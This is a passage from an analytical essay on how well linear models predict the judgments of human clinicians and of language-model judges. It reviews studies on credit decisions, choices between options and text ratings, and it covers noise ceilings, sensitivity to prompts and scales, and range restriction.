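Goldberg tested this on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The patients' clinics had diagnosed them as either psychotic or neurotic (the period's term for less severe disorders). Meehl had picked the task because clinicians thought it depended on reading patterns in the scores, which a weighted sum should capture poorly.

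Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgments without using the correct diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician did. The proportion was the same when he fitted the models on half of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the other half. When he used only 86 patients for fitting, the models still predicted better in 72% of the comparisons.

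Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians judge worse on some days than on others, while a formula is applied the same way every time. He also averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, which is another way to reduce the effect of bad days.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with the diagnosis (r_a) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Formula's correlation with the diagnosis | 0.31 | 0.33 |
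| R_s | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The formula had no advantage over the averaged ratings. Averaging raised the R² from about 0.59 to 0.79, so roughly half of the variance the linear model could not explain in a typical clinician's ratings was noise or individual quirks. C also rose, which suggests that the remaining unexplained variance was more closely related to the patients' actual condition.

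Goldberg also found that R_s was unrelated to accuracy. Clinicians whose judgments a formula could closely reproduce were no better at diagnosis than the others.

### Inconsistency or skill

Many policy-capturing researchers interpreted the residuals as inconsistency. Dudycha and Naylor (1966), whom Goldberg quotes with approval, thought that people tend to work out correct strategies but then fail to stick to them, and concluded that one should use the strategy without the person.

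But C was positive in six of the seven clinical samples in Meehl's data. The typical clinician therefore seemed to know something that the weighted sum left out, but nobody could say what it was. Goldberg tested 65 non-linear rules that clinicians commonly used against the part of the true diagnoses that a linear model missed. Only one was statistically significant, which is no more than chance would produce.

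Ganzach had more success by starting with the clinicians' residuals, finding rules that described them, and then testing those rules on the diagnoses. Two of the rules concerned *scatter*, which measures how far a patient's scores on a group of related scales spread around their own mean:

scatter = √(Σ (score − mean)²)

Suppose two patients are scored on two scales that indicate psychosis. One scores 70 on both, and the other scores 50 and 90. A formula with equal weights can't tell them apart because both average 70, but the scatter is 0 for the first and about 28 for the second. The clinicians tended to rate patients like the second as more psychotic. On the neurosis scales, more scatter made them lean towards neurosis.

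Under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so clinicians had good reason to give the highest score extra weight. Ganzach fitted the best known linear model on one collection of patients and tested it on another. Adding the two scatter rules raised the model's correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46, and from 0.41 to 0.45 when the two collections swapped roles. Across the 29 clinicians, relying more on psychotic scatter correlated with a higher C (r = 0.57).

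Some clinics had seen the MMPI scores before making the diagnosis, so the diagnoses treated as correct may have reflected the same clinical habits. The rules still worked at least as well for the 300 patients whose clinics had not seen the scores.

This result favors the clinicians only modestly, since the two rules added just two to three percentage points of explained variance. Another of Ganzach's rules described the clinicians' judgments but not the diagnoses, so some of the patterns they consistently relied on didn't help them diagnose patients. Still, researchers took almost thirty years to identify a valid pattern in the residuals, even though the judgments were based on just 11 visible numbers. Failing to identify what is in a residual therefore doesn't show that it is noise, or that it is anything exotic.

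### What replacing the judge settles

The success of Goldberg's models shows that, on that task, a typical clinician lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from reading patterns. The clinician may still have gained something from the patterns, since in the worked example the formula is more accurate even though C is 0.2.

A linear model's success in predicting judgments does not show that the judge thinks in weighted sums. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961) in which people learned a deliberately non-linear rule. After training, one participant's answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.84. The predictions of a linear model of that participant correlated with the correct answers at 0.89, even though no linear model can represent the rule exactly.

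*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) takes this further with *improper* linear models, whose weights are not the best available. The weights may be chosen by intuition, derived by imitating a judge, or all set equal. Dawes presents evidence that even these models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. In Goldberg's data, adding three of the MMPI scores and subtracting two others, without weighting any of them, gave a correlation of 0.44 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician and 0.46 for the best-fitting weights. If so many linear formulas predict better than the judge, the fact that the judge's own formula does so too is weak evidence that it has captured anything particular about the judge.

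A linear model of a judge also reproduces the judge's consistent errors. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) found that Meehl's clinicians gave far too much weight to signs of pathology. A linear model of those clinicians would give those signs the same excess weight in every case.

### Averages across many studies

In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) pooled 31 studies with 49 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to forecasting sales. They objected that earlier meta-analyses had corrected only for differences in sample size, and not for unreliable measurements or outcomes reduced to two categories, both of which lower correlations. They also noted that Karelaia and Hogarth (2008), who found experts less accurate than novices, had not taken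 the field of expertise into account.

| Average | Corrected for sample size only | Other corrections added |
|---|---|---|
| r_a | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| G | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| R_s | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| R_e | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Gain from replacing the judge | 0.07 | 0.23 |

They left C out of the analysis because earlier work had estimated its average at only 0.08. Solving the equation for C with the values in the first column gives about the same value.

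The average R_s of 0.77 corresponds to an R² of 0.59, about twice the running example's 0.30. The extra corrections raise R² to 0.72, but an adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished lowers R_s to 0.66, or an R² of 0.44. The corrections also depend on guesses. Kaufmann and colleagues had no field-specific reliability figures for judges in education and psychology, so they assumed 0.90. The gain of 0.23 is the formulas' corrected accuracy (0.62) minus the judges' uncorrected accuracy (0.39). With corrected figures for both, the gain is 0.17.

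Overfitting is a more basic problem, and none of the corrections that Kaufmann and colleagues describe deals with it. R_s is a correlation computed on the same cases used to fit the model. In several of the pooled studies, people predicted violence by 40 psychiatric patients from 19 cues. Even if their judgments were random, an ordinary regression on them would have an expected R² of 19/39, or about 0.49, and so an R_s of about 0.70. The human averages therefore can't fairly be compared with an out-of-sample R².

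Kaufmann and colleagues also call R_s "consistency" and describe it as the reliability of the judgments. This assumes that whatever the linear model misses is unreliable, which has long been disputed. R_s and reliability differed for Hoffman's second judge, because a good part of what the linear model missed in those ratings recurred when the judge repeated the task.

### Human ratings of written reasoning

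*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* provides a closer human counterpart to the running example. In a forecasting tournament, participants read other forecasters' explanations of their predictions and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5. GPT-4o scored the same explanations on patterns such as confirmation bias and reliance on facts. A LASSO regression on these scores and text length predicted each explanation's average rating, with a correlation of 0.74 across 5,190 explanations.

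The correlation of 0.74 is cross-validated, so it is out of sample, but only within one tournament. The study applied its formulas for forecasting accuracy, but not its formula for human ratings, to a second, independent set of forecasts. A correlation of 0.74 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.55. Much of the correlation came from length, since the square root of the word count alone correlated with the ratings at 0.62.

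These raters read free text, so the unexplained 45% or more of the variance could include the effects of features that nobody listed. Hoffman's judges saw only sheets of numbers, which ruled this out. Averaging also improved the formula's fit, as in Goldberg's data. Each text had about 11 ratings, and any two raters' scores correlated at only 0.33. If the raters are interchangeable, a formula that correlates at 0.74 with their average would correlate at only about 0.46 with a single rater, an R² of roughly 0.2.

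## How well linear models predict language models' judgments

Researchers have now fitted similar formulas to language models and found the same difference as in earlier work between judging a sheet of numbers and judging free text. When a language model works from a list of attributes, a linear model of those attributes usually predicts its decisions well. When it works from free text, linear models range from slightly better than guessing to about as accurate as they are on lists, depending mostly on where the analyst gets the features.

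### Credit applications and court cases

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) gave five language models 1,000 old German applications for consumer credit. Each application listed 20 attributes, such as loan duration, credit history and housing, and the language model had to classify the applicant as a good or a bad risk. They analysed 600 of the applications, half of which the bank had rated good, and fitted a *ridge* logistic regression for each language model. Ridge regression resembles the LASSO but penalises the squares of the weights, which shrinks them without making them exactly zero.

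In five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was between 0.907 and 0.944, where guessing would give 0.5.

The language models' decisions matched the bank's ratings in 44% to 54% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would (50%). Weller and Barkett also compared each language model's weights with those of a formula fitted to the bank's ratings. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated, and the five values lay between −0.25 and 0.06. So each language model had a fairly consistent policy that was almost unrelated to the bank's.

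Some of these models approved hardly anyone, which is a good reason to report the AUC. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants, or 33 people. A formula that always predicted a rejection would match 94.5% of its decisions without using a single attribute, but its AUC would be 0.5. (An AUC that rests on 33 approvals is also less precise than one from a model that approved half the applicants.)

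Inputs like these suit a linear model because, as with Hoffman's profiles, the analyst can't leave out an attribute or rate it wrongly. Weller and Barkett's coding also helps. They gave every category its own yes-or-no column, so each type of housing, for example, has a separate weight, and the linear model assumes a straight-line effect only for numerical attributes such as age. The format may also encourage the language model to do something like addition, since each line of the input is a separate, labelled consideration.

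The linear models fit well enough that their weights are worth interpreting. On average, the language models put less weight than the bank on the attribute that records marital status and sex (a share of 0.08, compared with the bank's 0.16). When the prompt described how the bank weighted each attribute, the share for the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35. The share for being a foreign worker fell in four of the five models, although the bank's policy gave it some weight. These shifts suggest that the weights reflect something real about how the language models decide. But real applicants' attributes are correlated, so any single weight may partly reflect the effect of another attribute.

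In a second study in the same paper, GPT-5.4-mini coded 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases on the right to a fair trial, using 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and access to counsel. A linear model of these cues predicted the court's rulings, rather than any language model's judgments, with an AUC of 0.714.

Ten language models also decided the cases. Weller and Barkett report how closely the weights these models placed on the cues resembled the court's (cosine similarity from −0.21 to 0.84), but not how well a formula predicts the models' decisions. The court's 0.714 would be a poor estimate of that, because the court saw the full case and its rulings could depend on things outside the 45 cues, while the language models worked from a structured profile.

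### Choices between invented options

Researchers can remove the correlations between attributes by inventing the cases. In a *conjoint* or discrete choice experiment, they build profiles from randomly drawn attributes, ask someone to choose between them and estimate from the choices how much each attribute matters. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) replicated a well-known conjoint experiment on immigration with GPT models in place of human participants. The replication used 10,000 random scenarios and nine attributes, including country of origin, language skill and profession.

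In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how well logistic regression predicts language models' choices between invented options. Four language models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Every option had four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level, and neither option in a pair was better on all four. For each model and type of option, Freedman and Toni fitted a regression to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on 100 new ones.

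The formulas correctly predicted 80.4% of the new choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 89% across individual models and themes. In a separate test with six attributes of hospitals, accuracy was 85% for GPT-5-mini and 89% for Qwen3-14B. Equal weights did well in Dawes's examples but were about 11% less accurate than the fitted weights here, so the fitted weights captured real priorities.

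Much of the fifth of choices that the formulas failed to predict seems to come from the models' inconsistency. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the attributes in a different order, the options swapped or the sampling rerun, any two of a model's choices agreed only 73% of the time. With that much disagreement, a predictor that gives one answer per problem can match at most about 84% of the choices, however good its features are, and the formulas came close to that limit.

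They also asked each model to name the attribute that had mattered most to its choice. The model named the attribute with the largest contribution in the formula 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two attributes differed, removing the formula's attribute from the problem changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. Some of those changes would have happened on a rerun, but the difference suggests the formula was the better guide to what would change the model's choice.

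### Free text with rated attributes

With free text, the analyst has to supply the features. One way is to get them from the judges, as Cao and colleagues did with their 87 attributes. Their logistic regression predicted about 82% of a judge's verdicts from that judge's attribute comparisons, averaged over 19 judges. On held-out pairs, a measure of how well the comparisons predict the verdicts was between 77% and 85% for four of the judges. With 87 weights and tens of thousands of pairs, overfitting can have added very little to either result.

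A linear model did about as well here as on Freedman and Toni's tidy lists, but the attribute ratings may merely restate the verdict.

A judge's overall impression may contaminate its ratings, but private favouritism can't explain much of the fit. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's own comparisons with one set shared by all judges, accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 82.0%. If an overall impression contaminates the ratings, the judges must largely share it. The judges agreed less on their verdicts. Two judges who agreed on at least 20 attributes and conflicted on none still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases.

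The fit also changed with the prompt. When Cao and colleagues told four judges to apply six named criteria, the original attribute ratings predicted the new verdicts about three percentage points less well for every judge. One might have expected the opposite, since a list of criteria sounds like an invitation to follow a formula. The result belongs to a judge together with its instructions, and an analyst can't assume that it carries over to a new prompt. (A later section deals with judges that fill in a scoring rubric and then give a verdict that doesn't follow from it.)

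### Free text with discovered features

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, obtained their features without collecting ratings, and their model fit much less well. They applied Movva and colleagues' sparse autoencoder method to 27,734 pairs of chatbot responses, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. They fitted a logistic regression to four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

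| Source of the 32 features | Features with a description that passed a test | AUC for GPT-5.1 | AUC for Claude | AUC for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the difference between responses | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, with the LASSO choosing 32 of 128 features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder on a network trained to predict the verdicts | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

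The AUCs in the first row are based on all 32 features, including the 14 without a reliable description, so using only those with a reliable description would probably do no better. Using the LASSO to select features for how well they predict the judge barely helped.

The last row shows that noise does not fully explain the low figures. For GPT-5.1, features from the trained network improved on guessing by 0.31, compared with 0.11 for the first method. The texts therefore contain a lot of information about the judge's choices that the readable features do not capture.

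This result could mean that the judges use features people would not think of, but it would look the same if each number from the network mixed several ordinary qualities, such as clarity, length and politeness, because such a mixture is hard to describe in a phrase.

Wedgwood and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the relation between the texts' embeddings and the verdicts is strongly non-linear. That may be right, but other differences between the models could also contribute to the gap. The autoencoder compresses 1,536 numbers into 32 without regard to the verdicts, so it can discard what the judge responds to. The network also receives the user's prompt, while the autoencoder receives only the differences between the responses. Fitting an ordinary linear model to the full embeddings would help to separate these explanations.

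Leakage is also a risk, because the network learned its features from the verdicts. If the final regression split the pairs differently than the network's training did, some of the test verdicts had already helped shape the features. I would be surprised if this explained a gap of 0.2, but it could exaggerate the gap.

The readable features are still informative. One describes responses that focus on "concrete structures, traditions, and measurable processes" rather than flexibility and uncertainty. All three language models tended to prefer such responses, while human raters tended to prefer the opposite. An analyst listing features by hand might well have missed this one, although it contributes to an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.66.

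### Word counts, essay audits and chat transcripts

Counted features can be highly significant and still predict little. In the ChangeMyView study by Chen and colleagues, eight of the nine textual features had a statistically significant association with the language models' judgments. The strongest was reply length, with an odds ratio of 1.36, so each step up in length went with 1.36 times the odds of a "persuaded" verdict. The length of the original post had an odds ratio of 0.83, and most of the others were closer to 1, the value that would mean no association.

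The odds ratios suggest that the features together would give an AUC of about 0.62, if each step is one standard deviation and the features are uncorrelated. With more than 48,000 judgments, even weak associations are statistically significant.

The audit of essay judges by Arnaudo and colleagues is at the other extreme. Four language models each made 2,000 comparisons among 100 essays by English learners, and another 2,000 among 100 persuasive essays by school pupils. The Brier skill was high for both collections, but some of it was due to leakage, because the feature scores come from other verdicts on the same essays.

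The result also provides little information about the features, because the formula predicts the winner from the difference between two essays' total scores, and any way of dividing a total among the features gives the same prediction. Testing how well the features predict verdicts would require scoring new essays on the features without using any verdicts about those essays.

A language model's writing seems harder to predict than its judgments. In an exploratory project with 100,000 chat transcripts, researchers had a language model list notable features of each user message and each response. They then used logistic regression to predict the response's features from the message's. This mostly failed, and most of the exceptions were obvious, such as Portuguese in the response after Portuguese in the message. Their measure of success was harsh for rare features, which may explain part of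 the failure.

### Fits around a single text

All of these studies compare judgments of many different items. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, instead fit a separate linear model around each text, using factors that the language model itself names. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the language model to classify a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review, and to report a probability.
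2. Ask which factors it considered and how much weight each one had. Repeated queries produce a long list, which the language model condenses into five factors.
3. Change the weights slightly at random, return them to the language model with the same text and factors, and ask for a new probability. Repeat this many times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probabilities from the altered weights.

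The average R² of these fits was between 0.16 and 0.42.

| Language model | Film reviews | Prompts that only look harmful | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These values appear to come from the same queries used to fit the formulas, which makes them too high. With 50 queries, the number in the paper's illustration, five useless factors would produce an R² of about 0.10 by chance.

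But R² can be low even when the factors are relevant. If a review is plainly hostile, the language model may report a 2% chance that it is positive whatever weights it is given. The probability then hardly varies, and almost all the variation left for the formula to explain is noise. Consistent with this, *LAMP* found higher R² for texts where the model was less certain.

The formulas also had lower squared error on reworded texts than always predicting 0.5 or always predicting the average. For this test, a language model rewrote each text to reflect different weights, the judge gave the new version a probability and a new set of weights, and the formula predicted the probability from those weights. The lower error is compatible with a low R², since predictions can be close to the judge's probabilities simply because those probabilities stay in a narrow range.

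In steps 1 to 4, the text stays the same and only the stated weights change. The R² therefore measures how consistently the language model adjusts its answer when someone edits its account of its reasons, not how much of the difference between reviews those reasons explain.

Local and global fits can disagree even when both use features of the text. Two judges serve as examples: the one from the previous section, whose score is (x − 3) × (y − 3), and one whose score rises one point for each point of evidence in an argument, plus a random error with a variance of 0.2.

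| Judge | R² across all items | R² close to one item |
|---|---|---|
| (x − 3) × (y − 3), no error | 0 | 0.99 |
| Evidence plus random error | 0.91 | 0.09 |

For the first judge, the local fit lets x and y vary by up to half a point around x = 5 and y = 5. Raising either one in that range always raises the score, and a linear model fits the scores almost perfectly. Across all items, the effects of x and y reverse direction and cancel out. For the second judge, evidence varies from 1 to 5 in the global fit but by only a quarter of a point either way in the local fit, so the same random error outweighs the effect of evidence there.

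An applicant needs the local fit to learn what would have changed a particular decision, while an auditor needs the global fit to learn what separates accepted applicants from rejected ones. A low R² in one fit is not evidence of a low R² in the other.

### Comparing the results

| Study | What the language model judges | Features in the linear model | Fit | Held out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weller and Barkett | Credit applications listing 20 attributes | The same 20 attributes | AUC 0.91–0.94 | Yes |
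| Freedman and Toni | Pairs of options with four attributes | The same four attributes | 80% of choices | Yes, new problems |
| Cao and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot responses | 87 attributes, rated by the judges | 77–85% (four judges) | Yes, new pairs |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Pairs of chatbot responses | 32 features from a sparse autoencoder | AUC 0.61–0.66 | Yes, new pairs |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | The same pairs | 32 features from a network trained on the verdicts | AUC 0.81–0.84 | Yes, but with possible leakage |
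| Arnaudo and colleagues | Pairs of student essays | Features scored from the verdicts | Brier skill 0.72–0.85 | New comparisons, same essays |
| *LAMP* | One text at a time | Weights of five factors the model named | R² 0.16–0.42 | Apparently not |

The choice of features has the clearest effect in the table. The two rows for Wedgwood and colleagues use the same judges, texts and metric, but their AUCs differ by about 0.2.

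The effect of the task is harder to isolate, because none of these studies tested the same language model on the same cases both as a list and as prose. A study could easily do this, for example by writing up each credit application as a letter. Cao and colleagues obtained a good fit with free text, so free text doesn't rule out an accurate linear model, but the analyst no longer knows that the list of features is complete.

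How well a linear model predicts judgments also depends on the choice of texts. Wedgwood and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, but the collection Cao and colleagues used includes benchmark questions that have them. A rating of correctness may be enough to determine the verdict on those questions.

An accuracy of 80%, an AUC of 0.81 and a Brier skill of 0.80 look alike but describe very different fits. If predictions and judgments follow a joint normal distribution and half the judgments are "yes", an accuracy of 80% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.89, while an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to an accuracy of only about 73%. By this conversion, the fit of Freedman and Toni's formulas is closer to the credit results than to the result with an AUC of 0.81.

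No row matches the running example, in which a linear model of rated features predicts numerical scores for free text. The closest match is Hemenway and Wolfe's essay scores, for which linear models had an R² between 0.26 and 0.86. The analyst can compare the example with the studies of choices by dividing the language model's 1,000 ratings into high and low at their mean. Under the same assumptions, an R² of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75 and an accuracy of about 68%. That would be a poor fit for a list of attributes, but for free text it falls between the results for readable features and those for features learned from the verdicts.

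## Variance that comes from noise and from the choice of items

In the running example, the language model judged each argument once. If the analyst had asked again, some scores would have been different, because a language model normally picks each word of its answer partly at random. The linear model gives an argument the same prediction every time, so it can't predict these differences, and neither could any other model of the text. Part of the unexplained 70% may therefore be unrelated to features.

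### The ceiling on R²

Write each score as y = s + e. Here s is the average score that the language model would give the argument over endless runs under the same conditions, and e is the deviation in one run. The deviations average zero for every argument, so they are uncorrelated with s and the variances add up:

Var(y) = Var(s) + Var(e)

Var(s) is the stable variance. The best possible prediction from the text is s itself, and its R² is

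highest possible R² = Var(s) / Var(y) = reliability

Researchers call this limit the *noise ceiling*. They estimate it by having the language model judge every argument twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The two runs share s but not e, so their correlation equals Var(s)/Var(y).

Suppose the correlation is 0.60. Of the total variance of 4, 2.4 is then stable and 1.6 is noise. The linear model explains 30% of the total, or 1.2, which is half of the stable variance:

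share of stable variance explained = R² / reliability = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50

The other 2.8 consists of 1.6 from noise and 1.2 of stable variance that the linear model missed. So non-obvious features could account for at most 30% of the total variance, not 70%.

The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability, as *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives, or 0.77 here. The reliability is easy to mistake for this maximum because it is itself a correlation. An analyst who made that mistake would square 0.60 to get a ceiling of 0.36 on explained variance, and would conclude that the linear model had captured 83% of what it could. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, mention the same confusion in neuroscience, where it has made models of brain activity look better than they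 are.

If the analyst averages k runs per argument, the noise variance falls to Var(e)/k and the stable variance stays the same.

| Runs averaged | Reliability | Expected R² | Share of stable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The analyst could report an R² of 0.30 or 0.48 for the same judge and features, depending only on the number of repeated runs.

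The reliability estimate is also uncertain. With 1,000 arguments, a correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.64, which puts the share of stable variance explained between 0.47 and 0.54. With 100 arguments, the interval for that share widens to between 0.42 and 0.66, even if the R² of 0.30 is exact. The correction accounts for noise in the judgments but not, as *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) cautions, for noise in the predictors, which here are the feature scores (covered in the next section).

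### How much judges vary from run to run

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare two responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the same model's most common verdict on that question. The rate of differing verdicts averaged 23.6% on about half of the questions and 2.9% on the rest.

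A flip rate of 14% lowers the ceiling on R² a lot, as in the earlier example of yes-or-no judgments. If a judge's usual choices are evenly split and every question has this flip rate, its individual choices have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12 is noise, so R² can't exceed about 0.52.

The two models also scored each response from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the 0.60 in the running example is realistic for a noisy judge.

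Other judges are much more consistent. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, and differences between repeats made up 7.8% of the total variance. That total includes differences in the models' average severity, which are constant for any one judge. Without them, the figures imply a reliability of about 0.91 for a typical judge. A linear model with an R² of 0.30 would then explain only about a third of the stable variance, and noise would account for little of what it left unexplained.

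A reliability close to 1 can also result from a technical error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, requested every judgment three times and at first got byte-identical answers in 99.8% of cases, because the service that relayed the requests had stored each answer and resent it.

Analysts often try to remove the noise by setting the *temperature* to zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the language model should always choose the most probable one. In Yagubyan's study this reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process requests, which can change a judgment when the options are almost equally probable. The order of the responses could also explain them, because the main experiment shuffled which response came first. If the temperature-zero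 runs did so too, a judge that always chose the first response would have a flip rate of about 50%, which is the rate one question reached.

### Wording, scale and order

A judge that gives the same scores on every run may still give different ones when someone rewords the instructions. Rewording can raise or lower every score by the same amount, which doesn't affect R² if all the arguments come with the same prompt, because the constant in the linear model absorbs the change. Rewording can also raise some arguments' scores and lower others'. An analyst who only repeats runs with one prompt can't detect this effect and will count it as stable variance.

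Suppose 0.6 of the 2.4 units of stable variance is specific to the prompt. Two runs with the same prompt still correlate at 0.60, but two runs with different prompts correlate at 1.8/4 = 0.45. The linear model explains half of the stable variance (1.2 out of 2.4), but if everything it explains is common to both prompts, it explains two thirds of the variance that recurs across prompts (1.2 out of 1.8).

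The right figure depends on the question. An auditor of a hiring tool with a fixed prompt should treat the 0.6 as stable, since it affects every applicant. A researcher who wants to know which features of an argument influence a language model's judgments should treat it as noise and collect judgments under several wordings. Repeating the runs within each wording also helps. Maier and colleagues show that a common estimator underestimates the ceiling if conditions differ between repeats, because it counts all the differences as noise.

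*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) illustrates how little we can learn from rerunning a judge. In a pilot, a judge scored 20 answers twice and gave identical scores, which makes the reliability exactly 1 whatever the quality of the judge. Zhu then simulated a judge that never varies under one wording but does vary between wordings. Studies with three wordings detected the variation and estimated the reliability at 0.87 on average, though single estimates ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99. In this simulation, a new wording shifts all the scores equally, which would change which answers clear a pass mark but would not change R².

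Yagubyan tested two equivalent prompts on ten questions with both models, and the preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases. But each preference was the majority of only 20 runs, so it could change by chance on a question where the judge picks each response about half the time.

The largest effects in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) are shifts in the average score. Ten recent models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 others for toxicity, on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points. The typical shift was 0.19 points, or 0.07 without the −3 to 3 scale, where the models probably treated zero as "neutral" instead of moderately toxic. Across all combinations of model, prompt and scale, the judges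 still agreed closely (an agreement coefficient of 0.96 for toxicity, where 1 is perfect). Such shifts matter to anyone who uses the scores directly, but they would hardly affect R² in an analysis that uses only one scale.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect. Making the prompt more or less detailed changed 2.5% of the verdicts overall and 17.5% of those on the 47 most disputed answers. But changing how much the models reasoned also changed 13.5% of the verdicts on the disputed answers, even though it had no significant effect on accuracy. Much of the apparent effect of the prompt may therefore be run-to-run noise.

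An audit needs a rerun with nothing changed to separate the two, and Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, included one. They reversed the rating scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", and converted the resulting scores back. Seven judges worked at temperature zero on five collections of texts. On a collection of news summaries, the results for two of them were:

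| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score on the reversed scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |

Gemma's scores depend far more on the direction of the scale, although repeated runs alone would make it seem the more stable judge. Reversing the scale reduced agreement more than a rerun did in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and collection. Even at temperature zero, one judge gave the same score twice in only 64% of cases on a ten-point scale.

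These percentages are not shares of variance, since a uniform shift of one point would reduce exact agreement to zero without affecting R². Some of the disagreement may also be confusion, because a scale on which 1 is the best score is unusual. There is some evidence, though, that reversing the scale changes how texts rank. Averaging the scores from both directions improved Gemma's rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries from 0.394 to 0.408. Gemma's scores barely vary between repeats, so averaging away run-to-run noise can't account for much of that improvement.

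Anand also measured the preference for whichever item comes first, and found that a system's response wins 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second. If the systems are evenly matched, an effect of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variance in single choices. The effect may be much larger for close pairs, unless the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Whole-number scores

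Most judges score in whole numbers, and rounding adds error. If the scores spread over many points, the variance of this error is about 1/12, or 2% of the variance in the running example. The effect is much larger when most of a judge's scores fall on two or three values.

Suppose a judge's unrounded scores are normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of half a point, and the judge rounds each score to the nearest whole number. A linear model that predicted the unrounded scores perfectly would have an R² of about 0.75 against the rounded ones. If the judge is otherwise consistent, an argument with an unrounded score of 7.4 gets a 7 on every run. The reliability is then 1, so correcting for reliability changes nothing, and about 25% of the variance is stable but unexplained even though the model is missing no features.

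Some run-to-run noise helps here. If a judge gives an argument a 7 on some runs and an 8 on others, the argument belongs in between, and averaging many runs recovers part of what rounding removed. The analyst can also ask for finer scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that ratings on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales differed from human ratings by 0.44 points on average, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Rounding is not the only possible reason, because one of the coarser scales was the troublesome −3 to 3. A 0–100 scale also gains little if the judge answers only in multiples of ten.

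### Items that differ too little

R² depends on how much the items differ, even if nothing about the judge changes. Suppose the analyst replaces the 1,000 arguments with 1,000 by experienced debaters, which all cite decent evidence and are logically coherent. The language model applies the same standards and is just as noisy, but the arguments differ less in evidence and logic, so R² falls, an effect psychologists call *range restriction*. Halving a feature's standard deviation divides the variance it produces in the judgments by four.

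| Arguments | Explained variance | Other stable variance | Noise | R² | Reliability | Share of stable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Half the spread in everything the judge responds to | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Half the spread in the listed features only | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

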